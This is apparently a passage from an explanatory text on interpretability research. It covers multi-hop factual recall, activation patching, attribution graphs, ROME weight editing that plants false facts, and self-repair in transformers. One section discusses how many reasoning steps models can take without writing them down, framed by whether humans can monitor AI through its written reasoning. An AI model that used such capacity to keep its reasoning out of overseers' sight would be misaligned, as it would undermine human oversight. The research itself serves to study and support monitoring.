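The spared and damaged tasks differ in more than the amount of reasoning they require. In most of the spared tasks, the model chooses among given options or finds the answer in the text, while most of the damaged tasks require it to produce words that aren't in the prompt. The results may therefore partly measure how much the model needs the J-space to produce such words.

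A comparison on a single set of math problems avoids this difficulty. Removing the J-space hurt Claude's performance much more when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out its reasoning. When Claude writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back from the text, so it doesn't have to hold it in the J-space.

### Why the second step can come too late

A model can store two facts and still fail to combine them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this in six Llama and Pythia models with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first step leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

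The study started with 82,020 questions and removed those that a model could answer through a shortcut. For example, it dropped a question with the answer "Yoko Ono" if the model also gave that answer to "The spouse of Imagine is". It then compared questions that a model got right with questions that it got wrong despite knowing both of the required facts separately.

Patchscopes, a method that has a model describe its own activations, showed when each name became available. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, "John Lennon" first became readable at the token "Imagine" around layer 8 on average, counting only the cases where it appeared. "Yoko Ono" became readable at the last token around layer 17.

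This order suggests why the second step can fail. If a prompt names John Lennon, the early MLP layers can add facts about him at his name, as they do for Merkel. In the two-step question, the model has to identify him first. Suppose that layers 5 to 10 store the fact about his wife, but the model doesn't represent him until layer 12. The vector can't go back through the earlier layers, so the second step works only if later layers can also supply the fact.

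Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by saving a vector from a later layer, running the same prompt again, and inserting the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This method, called back-patching, produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that the model had got wrong, depending on the model and the position. Back-patching doesn't change the weights, so the models already had the knowledge needed to answer those questions but didn't apply it at the right time.

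The percentages are upper limits, because a question counted as solved if any combination of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 combinations. The theory also predicts that the first step finishes later on the failed questions, and it did in four of the six models. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the intermediate name appeared around layer 12 on failed questions and layer 9 on successful ones. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier on the failed questions.

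In longer chains, the final answer can become readable before the intermediate steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On three-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 5 on average, while the two intermediate names appeared only around layers 15 to 18. The model may have reached some of these answers by association, without going through the steps. But the layers after the insertion may instead have produced some of the answers, a known weakness of Patchscopes.

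### How many steps can models take without writing them down?

This limit matters for people who want to monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that if models couldn't combine even two facts internally, they would have to write out their reasoning for many complex tasks. Earlier studies had found mixed evidence on whether models can do this.

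One difficulty is that a model may have seen the first and last parts of a chain together during training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions where this seemed possible. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the two facts 80% of the time if the unstated concept was a country, but only 5% if it was a year. This may be because models add the country to the vector for a person or city early on, since it is useful in many contexts, but add years less reliably.

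Newer models can also use numbers as the hidden step. To name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model has to recall the age, 86, and then the element, radon. The table shows the accuracy of three models on such questions when they had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

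With four steps, these models did little or no better than chance. Gemini's figures are less certain because users can't switch off its written reasoning. Answers with visible reasoning counted as wrong, but the model may sometimes have reasoned without showing it.

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which had nothing to do with the question. Without these numbers, Gemini's accuracy was 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions. The additional tokens give the model more positions at which to look up facts in parallel. They can't extend the longest chain of steps, because information still passes through each layer only once on its way to the answer.

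Scale seems to matter a great deal. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports results on a very simple two-step question for models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

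Researchers can also assess the most capable models by how long the same tasks take people. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). GPT-5.5 solved half of the tasks that take a person about three minutes, and the task length at which the best models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. This length can't be converted into a number of steps because it covers many kinds of tasks.

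GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, can take more steps than its predecessors. One question leads from a country's flag through its national drink to a physicist's first name. Astra answered it correctly without written reasoning on all 20 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so only once. Astra often failed on questions that also required rarer facts.

Astra may be a looped transformer, but Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats this as a rumor. Looping would address the problem Biran and colleagues described. If the model identifies John Lennon too late in the first pass, the second pass runs his vector through the early layers again, much as back-patching does.

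## Which positions, layers and heads produce the word?

Before a model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", hundreds of attention heads and dozens of MLP layers add something at each of the seven positions. The methods for finding which additions matter don't all measure the same thing, so a head that looks important by one method can look useless by another.

### Splitting the final score

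Direct logit attribution needs only one run of the model. Since each logit is a sum of contributions from the components at "is", so is the gap between the logits for "German" and "English". A component that added the vector $c$ contributes

$$c \cdot (u_{\text{German}} - u_{\text{English}})$$

to the gap. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What added to the vector at "is" | "German" | "English" | Gap |
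|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Head A, which attends to "Merkel" | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Head B, which attends to "tongue" | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Upper MLP layers | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Everything else | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 7.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 |

Head A contributes slightly more than the whole gap between the two languages. Head B raises both languages about equally, so it adds little to that gap, but without it the model might have answered "Germany". Splitting the gap between "German" and "Germany" instead would show head B's role.

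If there is no obvious wrong answer to compare with, one can subtract the average column of the unembedding matrix from the column for "German", as Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) do in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. This removes from a component's score any amount that the component adds equally to every logit, since such an addition doesn't change the probabilities.

The split covers only the last position, so head A gets all the credit even if MLP layers at "Merkel" did the work.

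### Swapping Merkel for Bill Gates

Activation patching can test any position. It compares two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the person's name:

1. Run the model on the Merkel prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which should lead to "English".
3. Run the Gates prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the Merkel run.

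If $D$ is the logit for "German" minus the logit for "English", the effect of the replacement is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Gates}}}{D_{\text{Merkel}} - D_{\text{Gates}}}.$$

The effect is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it restores the full preference for "German". For example, if $D$ is 2 for Merkel, −3 for Gates and −1 after patching, the effect is $2/5$, because the patch restored 2 of the 5 points of difference.

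Some results follow from the architecture. The vectors at "The", "mother", "tongue" and "of" are identical in both runs because they come before the name, so patching them has no effect. Restoring the final vector at "is" has an effect of exactly 1, because the model reads its answer from that vector. Restoring the embeddings of both names also has an effect of 1, because it turns the Gates prompt into the Merkel prompt. The informative results come from the layers in between, where the effect moves from the name to "is".

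The choice of the second prompt limits what patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about which country each leads. This finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that make the answer a country, because both answers are countries. Similarly, the swap with Bill Gates would miss a head that promotes all languages equally. Changing the relation instead, for example to "The home country of Angela Merkel is", could reveal that head.

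One can also patch in the other direction, from the Gates run into the Merkel run, to see what breaks the answer. Suppose the model identifies Merkel with a neuron that requires both of her names. Restoring only one name in the Gates run has no effect, because neither "Angela Gates" nor "Bill Merkel" activates the neuron. In the Merkel run, replacing either name breaks the answer. Now suppose that two heads each deliver enough of "German" to decide the answer. Replacing one of them in the Merkel run changes little because the other still works, but restoring either one in the Gates run is enough to bring "German" back. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two directions as separate tests, of what is sufficient to restore an answer and what is necessary to maintain it. (Models can also partly compensate for a disabled head, which makes the head look less important than it was.)

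Even a large effect doesn't show that a component computed the answer. The saved output of a late head depends on what earlier layers did with Merkel's name, so restoring it can bring back "German" even if the head only passed the word on. Path patching is more specific because it changes an activation only in the input to one chosen later component. It can show, for instance, whether an MLP layer affects the output only through a certain head, or affects it directly while the head amplifies the result.

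Patching results also depend on how success is measured. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between two logits over the probability of the right answer, because a probability can't fall below zero. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Two heads were known to work against the right name. Swapping the names left the original answer with an average probability of only 3%, so a head could hardly lower it further. Patching missed one of the two heads when they measured probability, but found both when they measured the logit difference.

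### The middle layers of GPT-2 xl

The best-known claim about where models recall facts comes from an early form of patching called causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied it to GPT-2 xl. Instead of using a second prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then restored one vector at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

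$$\text{indirect effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one vector restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15, about a third of the way through the network, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

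In a further test, the researchers restored a vector at the subject but kept the MLP outputs there in their noisy state. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring vectors in higher layers still did. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. (They also changed facts by editing the weights of such a layer, which is a different kind of test.)

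*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-J, using 501 facts. In that model, the earliest attention layers also had a strong effect at the subject's last token, probably because they combine the parts of the name.

However, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the middle layers depends heavily on the method. Instead of adding noise, they used 145 pairs of prompts and swapped the subject for a similar one, replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, for example. The peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 xl then hardly stood out, whereas with noise it was two to five times as high.

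Meng and colleagues also restored several neighboring MLP layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, and the peak from restoring single layers was fairly weak. The layers may work together, or restoring a whole block may keep corrupted information from entering between them. In either case, the result applies to the block and not to the layer at its center.

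Even the importance of the subject's last token depends on how it is measured. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the total effect at that token was 4.3 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens if they measured probability, but only 1.2 times if they measured the logit difference.

The researchers suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation as well as removing information. In the sentences about John and Mary, the heads that copy a name to the end put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the researchers swapped the names, the pattern stayed the same with the roles reversed. When they added noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. But noise doesn't always exaggerate a peak, since swapping tokens gave a sharper one for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

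These results weaken the claim that a few middle layers stand out, but not the broader claim that MLP layers at the subject tokens are important. Geva and colleagues found support for the broader claim without using noise. When they set early MLP outputs to zero, this removed most of the subject's attributes. Hochman and colleagues found that newer models enrich the subject over several layers that are often not adjacent, which also fits a less concentrated effect.

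### Attribution graphs

Patching shows that an MLP layer matters on the Merkel prompt, but not which of its thousands of neurons matter or what they represent. Attribution graphs, like the one that showed the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, break the computation into smaller parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

They first train a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive. In their cross-layer version, the features in layer $m$ take their input from the residual stream there and contribute to the imitated MLP output $\hat{y}$ of that layer and every later one:

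$$a^m = \text{JumpReLU}(x^m W_{\text{enc}}^m), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{m \le \ell} a^m\, W_{\text{dec}}^{m \to \ell}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training penalizes active features as well as errors in the imitation. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, so researchers can look up the texts that activate each one and give it a label such as "Texas".

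When the researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. They made the test hard on purpose by leaving out prompts on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

To study a single prompt, they correct the imitation by adding the difference between the real and the imitated output of each MLP layer. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which have no explanation. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization factors at the values they had on that prompt. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

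$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct paths between the two features, through the residual stream and the OV circuits of the frozen heads.

As an invented example, suppose a feature for Angela Merkel has an activation of 5 at "Merkel". Its only path to a "say German" feature at "is" runs through a head that puts 0.8 of its attention on "Merkel". With full attention, the head would pass on 0.5 units for each unit of activation. The weight is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the edge is 5 × 0.4 = 2. The sum of all the edges into "say German" is that feature's total input before the threshold.

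A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. With the default settings, the researchers remove about nine tenths of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behavior. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers group them by hand.

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an invented organization. The model completes the acronym with "DAG", a token that isn't in the prompt. In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying that word's first letter in the right place. These features activate "say DAG" features, which raise the token's score.

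Even when the outputs match exactly, the transcoder's features may work differently from the original MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features inside the original model and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses mostly matched the predictions.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program that draws such graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Users need only one prompt and transcoders for the model, and a version on the Neuronpedia website requires no programming. The graph can miss important steps if much of the influence comes from error nodes.

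### Why a head attends where it does

In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend. Attribution graphs can't show this effect because they freeze the attention patterns. They include what the OV circuits carry but leave out the QK circuits, which determine where the heads attend.

On some prompts, the graph omits the main thing one wants to explain. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph had a direct edge from the "B" in the prompt to the "B" in the output, but it didn't show why the model had attended to that letter rather than to "A" or "C".

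Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published in July 2025. If the vectors at the current position and at the source are both sums of features, the attention score before the softmax is a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, W_{QK}\, g_b^{\top} + \text{remainder}$$

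Here $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the feature vectors at the current position and at the source. The remainder contains bias terms and anything the features don't capture. On the multiple-choice question, the important heads had high scores for the right option because features at the end of the prompt interacted with "correct answer" features at that option. When the researchers moved the "correct answer" features to another option, the model chose that option.

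Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to an edge. This was impractical in the original graphs because the number of paths through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. They solved this by describing the residual stream with features at every layer, so that each edge passes through only one layer. As a result, edges through MLP layers are no longer exactly linear and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

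The method also helps explain how Haiku gets from "small" to "large" when it completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The original graph did not explain this step, but the new analysis found that a limited group of heads carried the transformation. Their attention came partly from "opposite" features at the end of the prompt and partly from "adjective" features at "petit". Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made the model produce "petit" or French synonyms such as "faible". The task therefore affects the answer partly by controlling where these heads attend.

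Another prompt asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and others when they didn't. Making these heads process "yellow" as if it were "red" changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the color of a banana and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

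The sum over feature pairs explains a single attention score, but after the softmax, the attention weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions. A head may attend to "Merkel" because the score for "Merkel" is high or because the scores for the other tokens are low. Researchers still have to check the other positions by hand.

### What the same head does elsewhere

A head that carries "German" on the Merkel prompt may not be specific to German, or even to languages. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built *HeadVis*, a tool for examining what a head does across a large body of text, and tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

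One early head had previously appeared in a study of how Claude measures line length. On ordinary text, it also connected the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". For years, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that no one had noticed from examples.

The multiple-choice head, in contrast, seems to have one broad function. On other text, such as dialogues, it also copied content that the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think this is a single behavior, but they couldn't define it precisely enough to test.

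Another head responded to places that don't belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The vectors for a country and its cities are normally similar, but this head's QK circuit reverses the relationship.

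This head also shows why looking only at which word a head attends to can be misleading. In one text, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and added features for Zambia to the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Information about a subject can therefore reach the answer from an unrelated token, although the Merkel prompt has no such token between the name and "is".

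### Tracing a prompt without a replacement model

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and introduce their own errors. Two methods from 2026 work directly with the original model and need only one run on the prompt.

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, starts with direct logit attribution and passes the credit backward. If head A contributed 2.1 to the gap between "German" and "English", UNPACK first divides this credit among the positions the head attended to, and then divides each position's share among the earlier components that supplied the query, the key and the value. For an MLP layer, it divides the credit among the neurons and then among the components that activated them. It repeats this until all the credit has reached the embeddings, so MLP layers at "Merkel" can receive credit for what head A later carried to "is".

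The researchers compared the results with interventions. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they scored how strongly each component fed into later ones, then blocked each connection and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Within a layer, the rank correlation between score and damage was 0.72 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. UNPACK also recovered three connections between groups of heads that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small by using path patching on the task about John and Mary. The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of the traces and typically ranked among the top three.

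But a component's credit can differ from its causal effect. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, even those that didn't involve the task. The researchers could tell them apart from the important heads only by comparing the results with control prompts in which no name was repeated. UNPACK can draw the graph from one prompt, but interpreting it sometimes requires a second.

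*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) focuses on why a head attends to a token. Its method, ACC++, splits the vectors at the attending and attended positions into the contributions of earlier components, and the head's QK circuit into separate directions. It then removes the most important combinations one by one until the attention falls below a threshold, and treats the removed combinations as the cause of the attention. On three standard tasks, the resulting circuits overlapped strongly with those found by patching.

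Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. A head in layer 16 combined "capital" with "is". The MLP in layer 17 then added a signal at "is" that made head 5 in layer 18 attend to geographic associations at "Dallas". This head moved "Austin" to the last position, where the MLPs in layers 18 and 21 and a head in layer 22 strengthened it.

This is the most specific answer so far about which heads and layers produce an unstated word, and its order matches the standard account of recall, in which the relation arrives before the head extracts the attribute. But ACC++ doesn't trace what led an MLP layer to produce its output, so it can't rule out that MLP layers at "Dallas" had already used the concept of Texas to find "Austin". The labels are also uncertain. An automated test found a meaningful description for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but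 only 31% of those in Gemma, in both cases on sentences like the one about John and Mary.

### Where concepts become readable

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the Jacobian lens to look for a general pattern in how models divide the work among their layers, which tracing a single prompt can't show. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaningful concepts appeared in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

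Several measurements gave the same boundaries for the band. Before the band, the lens's scores for different tokens looked almost random. Within it, a few tokens stood out, and the top word tended to stay the same across neighboring positions, as a passage's topic would. In the last few layers, the lens increasingly showed the model's next token. On the Merkel prompt, the activations at "is" should therefore shift in these layers toward the single task of producing "German".

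These measurements all depend on the lens, which might fail in the early layers, so the researchers also ran a test that doesn't use it. They blended the embeddings of two countries and put the blend at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation changed gradually as they changed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly between the two. Something does change at that depth, although the early layers may still contain concepts that the lens misses.

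Early layers can be important even when they don't produce a readable word. Meng and colleagues found the peak about 31% of the way through GPT-2 xl, and Yona and colleagues also found neurons for individual people in early layers. Depths aren't directly comparable between models, but if Claude is similar, it may largely identify Merkel before the lens can show anything about her.

The MLP weights in the band also amplify the lens directions more than other directions. The researchers put a vector of length 1 along each direction into the next MLP layer and divided the length of the output by the length for random directions. The ratio for lens directions was about 1 before the band, rose to about 10 within it, and fell again near the end. For the directions in which individual neurons write, it stayed near 1 throughout. This suggests that MLP layers respond strongly to concepts the model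 could put into words. But a direction never occurs alone in a real activation, and the researchers call the measure a first approximation.

To find the heads that pass these concepts between tokens, the researchers looked for OV circuits that transmit the lens directions strongly and keep them distinguishable. They called the top 1% of heads in the band "broadcast heads", and most of these were in the first half of the band.

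They then set the outputs of these heads to zero and checked how many of the top 25 lens tokens at each position stayed in the top 25. In the most affected layers, 67% stayed, compared with 86% when they zeroed the same number of random heads in the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. Broadcast heads therefore affect the concepts visible in the lens much more than they affect ordinary predictions.

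Some tasks depend more on the broadcast heads. When the researchers inserted a concept into the activations during the user's message and asked Claude what it had detected, removing these heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads didn't lower it. In that task, the concept has to travel from the user's message to the answer, much as information about Merkel has to travel from her name to "is". The experiment doesn't establish that the same heads carry stored facts. Removing them on prompts like the one about Merkel could test this.

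## Is the place that a test points to the place where the knowledge is stored?

Causal tracing, which restores one activation at a time in a damaged run, pointed to the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. If the weights of those layers store the fact, changing them should change the fact the model states, and the layer with the strongest tracing effect should be the best one to edit. Changing the weights works very well, but the tracing effect is almost useless for choosing which layer to edit.

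### Rewriting a fact in one matrix

Meng and colleagues developed a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by changing the second matrix of a single MLP layer. Suppose we want a model to answer that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is English. ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on "Angela Merkel" after 50 short random texts and averages the activations of the layer's neurons at "Merkel". This average is the key $k$.
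2. It searches for a vector $v^*$ that makes the model answer "English" when it replaces the layer's output at "Merkel". A penalty keeps the continuation of "Angela Merkel is a" close to what it was before.
3. It changes the matrix $W$ so that the key $k$ now produces $v^*$.

The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{C^{-1}k^{\top}\,(v^* - kW)}{k\,C^{-1}k^{\top}}.$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which neurons tend to be active together. Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $k\hat{W} = v^*$, as intended. The added term is a column of numbers times a row, so it has rank one.

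If the neurons have different activations $k'$, the edit changes the layer's output by

$$k'\hat{W} - k'W = \frac{k'\,C^{-1}k^{\top}}{k\,C^{-1}k^{\top}}\,(v^* - kW).$$

The fraction should be close to 1 when another sentence mentions Merkel, so the edit applies there too. If the fraction is 0.05 at "Gates", that position receives only 5% of the change.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, the model preferred the new answer 100% of the time, and 96.4% of the time when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, it preferred the original answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. On average, edits generalized best around layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had highlighted. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that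 they had found where the model stores facts.

### The mismatch

That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9 of this model, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME could change these facts too.

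For each fact and layer, the researchers measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. They then edited the fact in the same layer and calculated a rewrite score from the probability of the new answer before and after the edit:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

In layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

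A ceiling effect explains part of this result. The average rewrite score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing did best when they copied the tracing setup by training the model to give the right answer to a name with noise added. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

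If an edit works in almost any layer, its success in one layer is no evidence that the fact is stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using Alpaca 7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used a standard method that selects the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true from false answers and adds a fixed vector to their outputs. This made the model more truthful, and it worked much better than doing the same to 16 random heads. But when they used training to find the best intervention for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected one. For 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads, intervening on that head alone matched the effect of a trained intervention on all the heads.

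Hase and colleagues still see some use for causal tracing in choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But the layer it points to can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's connection to Paris in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three sentences the model had to complete.

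The mismatch has several possible explanations. The tests may disturb the model so much that their results are misleading about where it recalls facts. The knowledge may be spread over many layers, so no single layer is the right one to edit. Or an edit may override a fact without changing the weights that store it.

### When other components make up for a loss

A test that removes a component can understate its importance because other components may make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. When they replaced the output of an attention layer with its output from another prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less.

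Here are two invented examples of how head A's contribution to "German" can be much larger than the loss from removing it. In the first row, B is a backup head that contributes more when A is missing. In the second, B is an MLP layer that cancels 70% of whatever A adds.

| B's role | A adds | B adds | Total | B adds without A | Total without A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
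| Suppression | 3.0 | −2.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

In both cases, A contributes 3 logits, but removing it lowers the answer's logit by only about 1. Removing the backup head alone would lower it by 0.5. Testing the heads one at a time therefore suggests a combined effect of 1.5 logits, but removing both lowers the answer's logit by 3.5.

McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from the middle of the network and found that, across 1,209 factual prompts, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits. The model had never been trained with randomly disabled components, so it hadn't learned this self-repair as protection against such losses.

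In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for individual heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change expected from the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Some of it doesn't require any component to take over. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a scale factor $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model usually makes the vector shorter, so the remaining contributions count for more. If $z$ is the original logit, $D$ is the head's direct contribution and $S'$ is the new scale factor, the change is

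$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z - \frac{S}{S'}\, D.$$

For example, if the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect.

The amount of self-repair varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the right answer scored higher without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct their measurements by a fixed percentage. Rushing and Nanda also warn that an ablation can produce activations that no real text would, and that some self-repair may be a side effect of this.

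Self-repair makes removal tests unreliable for measuring how much a component contributes, but it is unlikely to explain the whole mismatch. Hase and colleagues also tried locating facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise, and the results still didn't predict where editing worked. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. Causal tracing, a gradient-based method, and the removal of MLP outputs gave closely matching results for where these models recall facts. In LLaDA, the best layers for editing closely matched those results, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing also worked well in many later layers where the tracing effect was weak. Three different tests are unlikely to share the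 same distortion, so at least in Dream, the mismatch seems to come from how editing works. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' findings, since it compares whole layers, not individual facts.

### More than one path to the same fact

The best evidence that recall is spread over many layers comes from Hochman and colleagues, who looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject's vector has to pass through. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 factual prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token.

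The first operation, called locking, freezes the subject's vector from a chosen layer onward. The researchers look for the earliest layer at which they can lock the vector at "Merkel" and still get "German".

The second operation, isolating, tests which of the earlier layers are necessary. The researchers choose a few layers and pass Merkel's vector directly from one to the next. The layers in between receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so if they were necessary, the model would tend to answer "English". The search produces a minimal path by starting at the embedding and always skipping as many layers as it can. In the illustration for the Merkel prompt, jumping from the embedding to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German". From layer 4, the search can jump to layer 8.

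The researchers then repeated the search but allowed the path to extend past the layer they had found through locking. This often produced a second, deeper path.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the subject's vector is ready | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the minimal path, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Minimal paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
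| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

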